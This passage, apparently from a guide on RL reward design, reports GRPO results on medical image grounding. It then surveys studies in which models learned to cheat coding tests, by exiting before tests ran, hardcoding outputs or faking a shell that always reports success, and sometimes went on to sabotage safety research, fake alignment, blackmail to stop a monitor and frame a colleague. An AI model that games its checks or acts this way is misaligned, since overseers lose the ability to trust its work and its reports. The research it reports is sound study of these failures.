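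Dukre and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 150,573 written explanations and then ran GRPO with a reward for IoU and valid format. For the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised the average IoU across all eight tasks by 0.37 points on a scale of 100. IoU rose by 3.13 points on object tracking but fell by 4.55 points on concept grounding, where the model sees a cropped picture of a lesion or organ and has to find the same thing in a full scan. The share of boxes on that task with an IoU of at least 0.5 fell by 6.7 points.

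The paper suggests that IoU rewards overlap whether or not the model has recognised the right structure. A box can overlap the target by luck, but this can't fully explain the drop in concept grounding, because the drop is itself measured in IoU. If the model had learned to increase overlap without understanding, its IoU on that task should have risen. The drop looks more like interference, where training on the other tasks made the model worse at this one, or a failure to generalise from the training images to the test images. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the same reward changed concept grounding by only +0.17 points, well within the margin of error. Each result comes from a single training run, and the team says it hasn't isolated the cause.

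If the team had tracked only the average, it would have reported a small success. A designer whose prompts cover several tasks should compute held-out success for each task. If success falls on one task, it is worth repeating the run with another random seed before changing the reward. In smaller runs with three seeds, GRPO changed the overall average by 0.06 points.

### Does exploiting a reward spread to other behaviour?

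A flawed reward can make a model bad at its task. Some experiments suggest that learning to cheat on the reward can also make the model behave badly elsewhere, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. Models that learned to exploit flawed coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Presenting the exploits as acceptable in the training prompt largely prevented the sabotage and pretense, although the models still exploited the tasks.

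Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B and GRPO. They made the tests for 103 programming problems wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. A program could still pass by exiting before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly, and the prompt hinted at these tricks. In runs where the model learned to cheat, misbehaviour rose at about the same time as the cheating. The misbehaviour included blackmail to stop a monitoring system and inventing an offence to frame a colleague. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was fine in this case kept misbehaviour close to the level in those runs.

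Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on many different exploitable coding tasks without describing the exploits beforehand. The models found many exploits on their own, and one replaced the system's command interpreter with a dummy that always reported success. They also cheated more often on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on six tests of broader misbehaviour stayed near zero. Supervised fine-tuning on bad examples did make both models broadly misaligned, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov also cite a reproduction by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned only in some runs.

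The spread of cheating to similar tasks is thus better established than the spread to blackmail or sabotage. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports that exploits learned in a small test environment carried over to new domains. It is unclear why broader misbehaviour appears in only some experiments. The model, the variety of tasks and the length of training may matter, as may telling the model about the exploits in advance, since this presents them as a recognisable kind of cheating.

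None of these experiments used a similarity reward. In all of them the model tampered with tests or faked results, which its training data would describe as cheating. A model that drifts towards the reference's vocabulary or writes longer answers isn't breaking any rule it could recognise. If the effect depends on the model treating its own behaviour as cheating, as the success of the changed prompts suggests, most exploitation of similarity rewards should be less likely to spread. A model that adds a comment to the original code and passes it off as a repair is closer to the behaviour in these studies. A designer who finds something like that should probably restart from a checkpoint saved before it began, because correcting the reward doesn't by itself undo what the model has learned.
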